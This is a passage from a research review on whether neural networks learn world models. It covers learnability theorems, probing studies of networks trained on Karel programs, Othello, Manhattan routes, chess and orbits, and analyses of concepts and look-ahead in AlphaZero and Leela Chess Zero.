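The learner in this model never sees a program's state or output. Running code helps with LEQ only if it reveals more than the oracle does. Running "print(leq())" produces True or False, the answer the oracle would have given, and a thousand runs that print True still leave M undetermined. A single run of "print(M)" would reveal M.

It therefore matters whether a system learns only that two things are equal or learns what a value is, and this is not the same as whether it learns from text or from execution. A pass/fail reward resembles an answer from the oracle, whereas an execution trace contains the values. Traces would not help, however, if the program hid M and allowed only comparisons with it. The learner would then face the same limit as software testing, where a finite number of tests cannot establish what a function returns for every input.

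Real text also contains more than assertions, such as documentation that states that M is infinite. Merrill and colleagues suggest modelling such information as further oracles, but do not analyse them. Their theorem shows that assertions are not always enough, even with unlimited data, but not that a language model cannot learn Python from text.

A different limit applies to what a speaker intends. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty about an intended meaning M, given an utterance U, into two parts:

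H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even when the listener knows the context C, and only the context can resolve the second. Suppose a user asks a system to delete "my old notes" and could equally well mean any of four folders. The uncertainty is then two bits, and a system that has only the request can pick the right folder at most 25% of the time, however much text it has trained on. The text of a self-contained program determines its output on a given input, so the uncertainty about that output is zero. The limit therefore applies to what people want from programs, and leaves open how well a system can learn what programs do.

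### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The idea that success requires a model of the world is old. A well-known 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby supposedly shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. They prove the more substantial result that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

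The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and a goal may let the agent choose between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

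The agent receives a goal as input and need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it only has to satisfy a regret bound:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

A researcher recovers a transition probability by offering the agent bets. For example, a stiff door might open on 30% of pushes and then swing shut. The agent can step left and then try to see the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or step right and try for more than k. Its first step shows which outcome it is betting on.

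| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

The best agent switches sides at k = 3, the median number of openings. The researcher subtracts 0.5 from 3 and divides by the 10 pushes to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The researcher never has to watch the door, and can recover the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

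A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point. With δ = 0.4, it could already bet on "at most 2", because 38.3% is more than 60% of 61.7%. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability p, the error is never more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, because each push adds two steps, reaching the door and getting a particular result, and the first step also counts. For the door and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with δ = 0.9 would also reveal the probability to within 0.05, but it would take 900 pushes instead of 100.

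The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door fell off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, an agent that treated this as impossible would still choose correctly in bets about 100 pushes. The theorem therefore allows for a Go program that usually wins but badly misjudges some unusual positions. When every transition is certain or impossible, as when an interpreter executes a line of code, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bound is zero too. But this holds only if the agent satisfies the regret bound for goals that involve every transition, including the unusual ones.

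Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With bets of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, because the researchers built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, not that other kinds of training produce one.

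### One-step goals, random choices and hidden states

The result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose an agent wants a door open, and pushing opens it 30% of the time and pulling 20%. The agent should push, but it should also push if the figures are 90% and 80%, so its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent makes the best choice for every one-step goal, its choices need not put any bound on any transition probability.

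*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half. Otherwise an agent could flip a coin for every bet and win half the time, which is at least half as good as the best possible result, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. One could ask the agent to bet either that the door will open on a single push or that several pushes in a row will all fail. An agent that always makes the better choice bets on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. Those two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening on each push is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

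The theorem still holds when the agent cannot see the state, because the goals have no time limit and refer to the true states. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Only its first step, the bet, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on how the goals are described. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

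*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead defines success by observations. It concludes that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to different predictions, but not that the memory must encode the hidden dynamics. For fully visible environments, the paper also requires the regret bound to hold only on average. This adds an error term proportional to the average regret, and longer goals do not remove it.

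### Systems trained for a single goal

These theorems apply to agents that can take many different goals as input. A chess network trained by self-play has only the goal of winning, so a researcher cannot give it the goal of betting on how often an opponent will move a bishop. The theorems also assume that the environment can return to earlier states and that its probabilities are fixed. In chess, captured pieces do not return unless a new game counts as part of the same process, and the probabilities change during self-play because the opponent keeps changing.

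Success at one goal carries some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions, where every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. It proves that the best policy for a single reward function carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, only enough to identify one policy among all the possible ones. A full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities.

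More goals do not always remove the uncertainty. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies agents that act optimally for every reward that depends on the current state and action. Different environments can still have exactly the same optimal actions for all these rewards. The table gives an example calculated from Batra's formula, with two states, A and B, and rewards that lose 20% of their value with each step of delay.

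| State and action | Chance that A comes next in environment 1 | Chance that A comes next in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, push | 30% | 25% |
| A, pull | 75% | 75% |
| B, push | 40% | 50% |
| B, pull | 22% | 30% |

For any policy and any such reward, the difference in value between states A and B is 0.9 times as large in environment 2 as in environment 1. But the choice of action changes the chance of reaching A by more in environment 2, by 50 percentage points instead of 45 from state A and by 20 instead of 18 from state B. These effects cancel, so the best action is always the same in both environments.

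Rewards that depend on which state comes next usually remove this ambiguity, much as the bets on the door do. Rewards for the current state alone, such as a reward for being in a won position, reveal even less. Batra proves that many such alternatives exist when every transition has a nonzero probability, a condition that the rules of chess don't meet. Still, the result shows that perfect play for a very wide range of rewards can fit more than one world model.

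An incomplete model may be an advantage for a system with limited capacity. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as equivalent if they lead to the same value estimates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Enlarging the set excludes more models until only the true one remains. With a smaller set, a system can save capacity by learning a simpler model that is still good enough for planning. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games without receiving a model of their rules, appears to fit this description. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a simplified version of its training objective limits how far its model can depart from value equivalence. Training to win therefore favours a model that is right about what affects winning but may omit other details.

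Coding models are closer to the agents in the theorem, because they take a different task as input each time. However, they train on a limited range of tasks, and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves only that competence across a fixed distribution of tasks implies a partial world model. The tasks may also require very little. If writing a whole program counts as a single action, "write a program that returns 20" is a one-step goal. A model could achieve every goal of this form by writing "return" followed by the number, without representing what a loop does. An agent that edits files, runs code and reacts to the results over many steps faces goals more like those in the theorem.

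None of these conditions concerns how an agent became competent. If a base model could achieve enough goals with an interpreter, it would have to encode the interpreter's behaviour, just as a model trained by reward would. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect more understanding from training on executable feedback than from training on text, unless the feedback makes the model competent at more goals.

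### How an agent might store the model

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses it to plan, or that it knows its environment in any deeper sense. An agent could store the correct bet on the door for each value of k. That list would determine the 30% without containing it as a separate quantity, and a probe might not find a simple representation of the probability in the agent's activations. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices do not reveal the model, even though a probe would find it.

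A few results concern the agent's internal state. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must act well in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical doors, except that one opens only when pushed and the other only when pulled. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the door with something in memory that distinguishes the buildings, such as the colour of the lobby or the fact that an earlier door opened when pulled. Yamin and colleagues prove that the agent's memory must differ between the buildings. To prove that it also includes a description of how the door works, they have to assume that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a range of goals that test what happens next.

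## What models learn from programs and game records alone

How much a system learns without feedback is the baseline for judging whether feedback improves its understanding of its domain. Researchers have studied this by training small networks from scratch, only to predict the next token, in domains whose rules they know exactly, such as a toy robot, board games, the streets of Manhattan and planetary orbits.

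### A robot-control language

Karel is a teaching language for steering a simulated robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used five of its commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, without loops or conditions, and ran each program on five random grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids with their results, followed by the program. A 350-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict this text. After training, when given five starting grids and their results from an unfamiliar program, it wrote a program that produced all five results 92.4% of the time.

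The training text shows the result of running every program, though not where the robot is partway through, so the network did not learn from form alone in Bender and Koller's sense. The pairs of grids are in effect unit tests, and Bender and Koller thought a learner would need special equipment to interpret those. This network had none. It learned what the commands do from the recorded results of programs in the training text, and training never ran the programs it wrote itself.

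The network learned in three phases. For the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every problem with nine "pick up a marker" commands. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct by the end of that phase. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

Jin and Rinard used probes to test whether the network tracked the robot while writing a program. After each command, a probe predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. During the second half of the network's training, the probes' average accuracy rose almost in step with the share of correct programs. For the simplest probe, the share of correct programs accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

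However, a probe trained on robot positions could learn to carry out the commands itself, even if the activations contained only a list of the commands so far. To test for this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, recalculated the robot's path, and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations contained only the list, the new probes should learn the changed meanings about as easily as the original probes learned the real ones.

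| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, so the real meanings are easier to decode from the activations than the altered ones. But swapping left and right lowered the most powerful probe's accuracy by only 1.7 points, which suggests that such a probe can compute much of the answer by itself. The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because four of the five reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, and this may make its direction harder to track.

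The evidence that the network plans ahead is also weak. Before the network had written its next two commands, the two-layer probe predicted the robot's state after them with 77.3% accuracy. Assuming that the robot's state would not change was 75.6% accurate. For one command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

Changing the meanings for a new probe doesn't change the network's activations, so it can't show whether the network uses the robot's state to write programs. In the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to answer that question.

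### The board inside Othello-GPT

Work on the board game Othello provides that missing evidence. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to reconstruct the board to work out the legal moves.

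In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

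A small neural network used as a probe recovered the board from the activations, misjudging 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when applied to a randomised network. Linear probes at first had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had used the wrong labels. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. This is an efficient way to store the board, since the same rules apply to both players.

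Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe gave a different state for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They counted illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where memorised games would not help. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding one fixed direction to the activations.

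The network does not rely only on its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the complete board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network may combine several methods.

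In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also recovered the board, with up to 99% accuracy, from seven language models they trained on Othello. The results depend on the training games. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on championship games instead of random ones, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. There were far fewer championship games, about 140,000. They also show less about which moves are legal, because experts avoid bad legal moves as well as illegal ones.

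### Two measures of a world model

Predicting a legal next move can be very easy. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays put (S). L is illegal at position 1, and R is illegal at position 5. A program that always predicts S never predicts an illegal move, but it does not track the walker's position.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three next moves, so they differ only in which longer sequences they allow. For example, LL is possible from position 3 but not from position 2. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base two measures on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They count a sequence as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

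The compression test checks whether a model treats two histories the same way when they end in the same state. R and RRL both bring the walker to position 2, so the model should accept the same continuations after each. The model fails if it accepts RRR after one history but not the other.

Distinction tests whether the model treats different states differently. For example, the model should accept LL after RR but not after R. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The program that always predicts S scores perfectly on compression because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

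### Taxi routes and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both almost always predicted a legal next turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starts and destinations.

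In a further test, the researchers forced detours. At each step there was a 10% chance that they would replace the network's choice with the legal move it had given the lowest probability. They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

| Training records | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
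| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

In both domains, the network trained on purposeful behaviour failed almost as soon as someone else chose a few of its moves. Networks trained on random behaviour did much better, but the random-walk taxi network still produced valid routes only 51% of the time when each step had a 75% chance of a detour.

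Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They used the real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes at the same error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than a good map that the network occasionally failed to follow.

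They found a similar pattern in large language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved every one of their puzzles about seating three people, but its compression score was 0.21. When two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different verdicts on the same further statement.

### A faithful map used unreliably

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion about Manhattan in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. They averaged its activations at each intersection and used these averages to work out where the taxi was on new routes. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. Another probe, given the activations and a legal move, identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even for intersections left out of its training.

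They also confirmed that the network uses its representation of the taxi's position to choose turns. When a taxi was one turn away from its destination, they edited the network's activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, where a different turn would reach the destination. The network chose the turn that fitted the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

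According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then suggest a turn that is legal only there. This is most likely when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. In training, 0.1% of states met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. These errors are systematic, which may explain why random mislabelling did not reproduce the strange map.

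The low compression score has a similar explanation. Of 146 pairs of routes ending at the same intersection, 94 failed the test, yet the activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair. The network made its errors later, on the long continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a demanding detour test rose from 63% to 72%, but much of the failure remained.

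In their results, the network trained on shortest routes still did poorly. By the same test, its activations reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections. It had learned the direction of the destination but apparently little of the map.

Some of the random-walk network's weakness may come from too little training or from the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. This network had a compression score of 0.65. With random detours at 75% of steps, it produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% for Vafa and colleagues' network. The two networks also differ in size, so training time may not be the only reason for the improvement.

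Teoh and colleagues argue that training puts little pressure on transformers to condense a route into a current position, because they can access the whole route at every step. They therefore trained another network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Its compression score was 0.71, and 95% of its routes were valid when it faced the same detours. The improvement came from the same records, with no access to the streets themselves.

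### Chess against an awkward opponent

A network can make few errors in ordinary play and still be easy to provoke into making them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games, then played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and got one from all 24. One network, trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network considered most likely, 67% when the opponent moved at random, and 97% when the opponent always chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

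Training on random games did not always work better than training on human ones. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games against the random opponent. This may be partly because it tended to win quickly, which left fewer chances for an illegal move.

Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the boards found by probes explain how these networks choose moves. They tried an opponent that picked moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this worked 54% of the time, compared with 67% for random moves. They conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their networks. However, their probes read only the last layer, while Li and colleagues' successful Othello edits began in the middle of the network. A chess network might use the board in its middle layers and keep only an unused trace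 of it in the last.

### Learning new tasks and physical laws

Another test for a world model is whether it helps a network learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each state in a domain a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a small number of labelled sequences. On the five-position line, for example, a network that groups sequences by the position they lead to should give R and RRL the same label.

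Othello transformers did badly on this test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while networks that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71. They scored 0.62 for treating different boards differently, while those networks scored 0.84. An internal representation of the board that controls a model's predicted moves may therefore be of little use for learning other facts about the board.

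Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. When they trained networks to output the full board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still implied the correct set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network similarly grouped intersections with the same legal turns. They consider this grouping helpful, since confusing two such intersections does not immediately cause an illegal turn. It makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move, but less so for one that must answer other questions about the same state.

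In their best-known example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and some of the formulas did not include distance.

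*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the researchers presented the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours, and it had only partly learned their order. With continuous coordinates and noise added during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. With a long record, a network can just continue the curve, but with only the latest positions it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing.

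The records also contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which is part of the formula that the network was supposed to find. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. Pushing the planets would reveal their masses.

### Errors that feedback might correct

Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network show that next-token training can give a network a representation of its domain's state that it uses. Both learned from huge sets of records that a program produced by choosing legal actions at random. Published code is probably more like the championship games, because it consists mostly of programs meant to work and rarely shows what happens when a line is wrong.

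Feedback could supply some of this missing information. When a network proposes a move that no expert plays, a program that enforces the rules can show whether the move is illegal or merely bad. An interpreter can do the same for an unusual line of code. The planets example shows a more basic limit. Some facts never appear in records of undisturbed behaviour, so a learner can discover them only by acting or by reading about someone else's experiment.

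Training on a system's own attempts would also expose it to the situations that its mistakes create. A taxi network would spend more time lost and far from its destination, where the network trained on random walks did worst. But researchers could also generate more records of such situations without letting the network act, so the situations that the training covers are probably what matters. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks to predict every legal move in each recorded position, not just the one played. This gave the networks more information about the rules, but for those trained on 10 million random games, it raised the rate of illegal play against a random opponent from 67% to 87%.

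Feedback does not directly address some other causes of error, such as coordinates presented as unrelated tokens. Liu and colleagues fixed that problem by changing the input, and Teoh and colleagues improved the taxi network by changing what it had to predict. If a network trained with feedback does better than one trained on records, the cause could be new information in the feedback, training that covered different situations, or an objective that favoured a better internal state. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give the comparison network records of the same situations.

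## What self-play networks know about their games, and where they fail

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, was given the rules but no human games. Its knowledge of chess must therefore come from the rules, its own play and the program's design, so it shows what a system can learn from an environment's feedback without any text. Researchers have found a lot of knowledge inside such networks. They have also beaten a superhuman Go program with a trap that a fairly new player could avoid.

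### The self-play loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network receives the board position as input, so unlike Othello-GPT it does not have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. It outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Both are uninformative at first because the network's initial weights are random.

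Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search uses the two outputs to explore possible continuations. From the current position, it follows a sequence of moves, favouring those that the policy rates highly, those that have led to good positions so far, and those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the value to a running average for every move on the path. If the path ends the game, the search uses the actual result instead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained a version that repeated this process 800 times before every move.

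Suppose that a position has three reasonable moves and that the search divides its 800 visits as follows.

| Move | Policy before the search | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | 60% | 200 | 25% |
| Retreat the queen | 30% | 40 | 5% |
| Sacrifice a knight | 10% | 560 | 70% |

The network alone would have captured the pawn. The search followed the sacrifice far enough to find that it led to better positions, so AlphaZero will probably sacrifice the knight. The same network plays both sides until the game ends. Training then moves the policy towards the shares in the last column and the value towards the game's result. In McGrath and colleagues' version, a newer network took over the games after every 1,000 training steps, for a million steps in all. Each new network starts its search from better guesses, so the same 800 visits are more useful. To vary the games,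 the program added noise to the policy and chose its first moves partly at random.

AlphaZero's search provides a separate training target for every move of the game, which gives the network much more information than a pass/fail reward would. The program also applies the rules throughout the search to work out exactly what each move does to the board.

### Human concepts without human games

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned concepts that human players use. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts including king safety, threats and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activations at every layer and many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

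Probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board itself. Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run followed a very similar course. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from the human concepts. Material, the pieces each side has left, was the most important concept early in training. King safety and mobility became important only later.

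These results are correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show that the network uses king safety to choose its moves. Probes for human concepts also cannot detect ideas that people lack. But the improvement probably comes from changes in the network rather than from the probes, since the method and the positions were the same at every stage of training.

Work on the board game Hex comes closer to showing where such concepts come from. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. Beginners soon learn the bridge, a pair of same-coloured pieces that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

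*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested an AlphaZero-type program for the bridge and eight other concepts at 21 stages of training. As a control for their probes, the researchers scrambled the boards, moving the contents of every cell to another cell in the same fixed way. This kept the information on the board but destroyed its meaning, and the probes did better on the real boards. The researchers also built 100 boards for each concept. On those for the bridge and similar connections, a player would win by using the concept and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all the concepts that help a player connect.

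The full program, with search, began to pass the tests before the policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the concepts seem to originate in the search and that the network learns them later. This is strong evidence that an environment can teach a network something new, since the search works by applying the rules and the network had no text to learn about bridges from. However, a program could pass all of the winning tests by following the cruder rule "break a chain that the opponent is about to finish". The researchers also did not check whether misreading a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake there.

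### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If self-play teaches more than people know, a network may hold concepts that no one has named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it rejected. They assumed that a concept explains the preference and corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines after t moves, the method finds the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

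v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker AlphaZero network. They trained this student network on positions that exemplified a concept, then tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the rest. A concept passed only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's direction better than activations from human games could.

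One of the resulting puzzles illustrates such a concept. White wants a bishop on a certain square, and the grandmaster who saw the puzzle moved it there at once. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked a black pawn into advancing to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a pawn like this is an old idea, but they think the new element may be its use to prepare a sacrifice whose benefits emerge only slowly.

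Four grandmasters took part in the study. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

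Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a considerable improvement for players of this strength, but the study describes no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for odd moves in general. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is better for networks than for people.

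### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero's search explicitly examines future moves, but its network might have learned only to recognise promising patterns. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that choosing a strong move is not necessarily evidence of planning.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internal workings of the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. This network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that chooses the knight move by looking ahead has to represent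 something about h4 before the rook moves there.

The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the second run into the first. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would have reduced it only to about 37%. A probe could read the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

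They also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. A single connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it had an effect at least as large as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Most of these began with a sacrifice. The study therefore shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. It also found that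 how the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

The network may find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles the correct move ranked first in a middle layer and then dropped to a lower rank. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Jenner and colleagues' tests found the same signs of look-ahead in both groups, though the effects were somewhat smaller in the unsolved puzzles.

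The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the unsolved puzzles, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. Its last layers give more weight to safety. When the researchers changed the activations just before the final layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had solved before. The researchers did not determine how the last layers produce the preference for safety, and they tested its cause in only one network.

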